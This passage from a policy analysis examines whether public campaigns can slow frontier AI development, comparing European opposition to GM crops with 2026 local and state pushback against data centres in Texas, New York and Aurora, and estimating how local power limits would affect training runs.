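In Europe, campaigners such as Greenpeace opposed genetically modified crops, and the European Union approved no new ones between October 1998 and May 2004. Several governments refused to support approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. But trust in food regulators had already collapsed after the British government announced in 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. The United States regarded the European policy as an unjustified trade barrier. American farmers kept planting the crops, and by 2004 most of their soybeans were genetically modified.

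In both cases the company needed official approval before it could operate or sell. Opponents could delay it by persuading a governor or a few ministers to withhold approval. Frontier models need no equivalent approval in the United States or the EU, so AI campaigners have to persuade the developers themselves or first get a law passed.

### Opposition to data centres

Opponents have had more success against data centres, which need permits and grid connections. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that this matched the scale of opposition in all of 2025, and that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833. The project total includes delays as well as cancellations, so it overstates the capacity developers have permanently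 lost.

Texas had the largest pause. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid before approving any more. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) gives grid reliability as a reason, because companies had requested 474 gigawatts, more than five times the record peak demand. Abbott also complained that companies had ignored a state survey of their water and power use. Only 28 of 377 had answered it, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

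WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) reports that Abbott's order came amid a growing public backlash. Abbott was also running for re-election against Gina Hinojosa, who often criticised his support for data centres. Public opposition therefore probably contributed to the order, but it concerned electricity bills, water and noise, and the order did not mention the dangers of advanced AI.

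Governor Abbott's pause on data center approvals in Texas had large gaps. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) notes that it did not cover sites with their own power plants. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), told clients that the directive was not a moratorium on development. As of August, the grid operator, ERCOT, had not moved its April 2027 deadline for studies of the largest projects.

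Abbott extended the halt to state permits on 21 September (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The environmental regulator resumed its normal reviews eight weeks later, on 16 November. The first permit after the freeze apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, 2026). Reflection and Anthropic rent chips from SpaceX, so the freeze may have delayed them, as well as xAI, by a few weeks at most.

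Texas may pause data center permits again, and for longer, after Hinojosa takes office in January. She defeated Abbott in November, and FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she promised an immediate moratorium until legislators write stricter rules.

Voters elsewhere want limits too. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that 46 of the 47 local measures decided by 4 November came out in favour of tighter controls. In July, New York stopped issuing permits for large new data centres for up to a year, although AP notes in *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) that few of the largest had gone there anyway.

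Data centre developers can often move elsewhere or apply before restrictions begin. In Aurora, Colorado, opponents defeated a 500-megawatt project in November, and the council paused new applications across much of the city. OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026) reports that Microsoft had filed plans for another data centre hours before the pause began.

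Many of the new local rules would still allow a modest training run. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives 25 megawatts as a typical limit. That is enough to power about 23,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of power to chips at the end of 2025. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a cluster that size could complete a run of 1e26 FLOP in about three months, but a run as large as Grok 4's would take about 15 months. The limits would therefore do little to stop a newcomer at such a site from passing a fixed compute threshold, but they would be a much bigger obstacle to matching the largest runs.

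The National Law Review also expects sites that already have power and approval to become more valuable and possibly more expensive to rent. This would favour the leading developers, which already have the most capacity. But they also need the most new sites, so the limits could slow them more than they slow a newcomer. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so either effect would mostly appear in models trained from 2028 onwards.

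### Whether campaigns work slowly

Supporters of campaigning can argue that three years is too soon to judge it by release dates. Most heads of the leading companies declined to sign a call for a pause in 2023, but by 2026 several were asking for the means to arrange one. Companies had also made public promises that campaigners could hold them to, such as Google's in Seoul. These changes could make a licensing law easier to pass, although growing AI capabilities and the incidents of 2026 may explain most of them.

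Public opinion gives the argument some support. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* cites an exit poll from the 2026 midterms in which most voters thought AI did more harm than good. Those voters also tended to oppose a data centre in their community. Politicians who have seen an incumbent governor lose may want to act on both concerns. But voters who dislike data centres because of electricity bills may be satisfied with cheaper power and have no interest in delaying a model.

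A law passed in 2028 could still affect a release expected around 2030, though sceptics can object that legislation is too slow for this industry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to say hello. Unlike the voluntary pauses so far, a law could bind a newcomer as well as the leaders.
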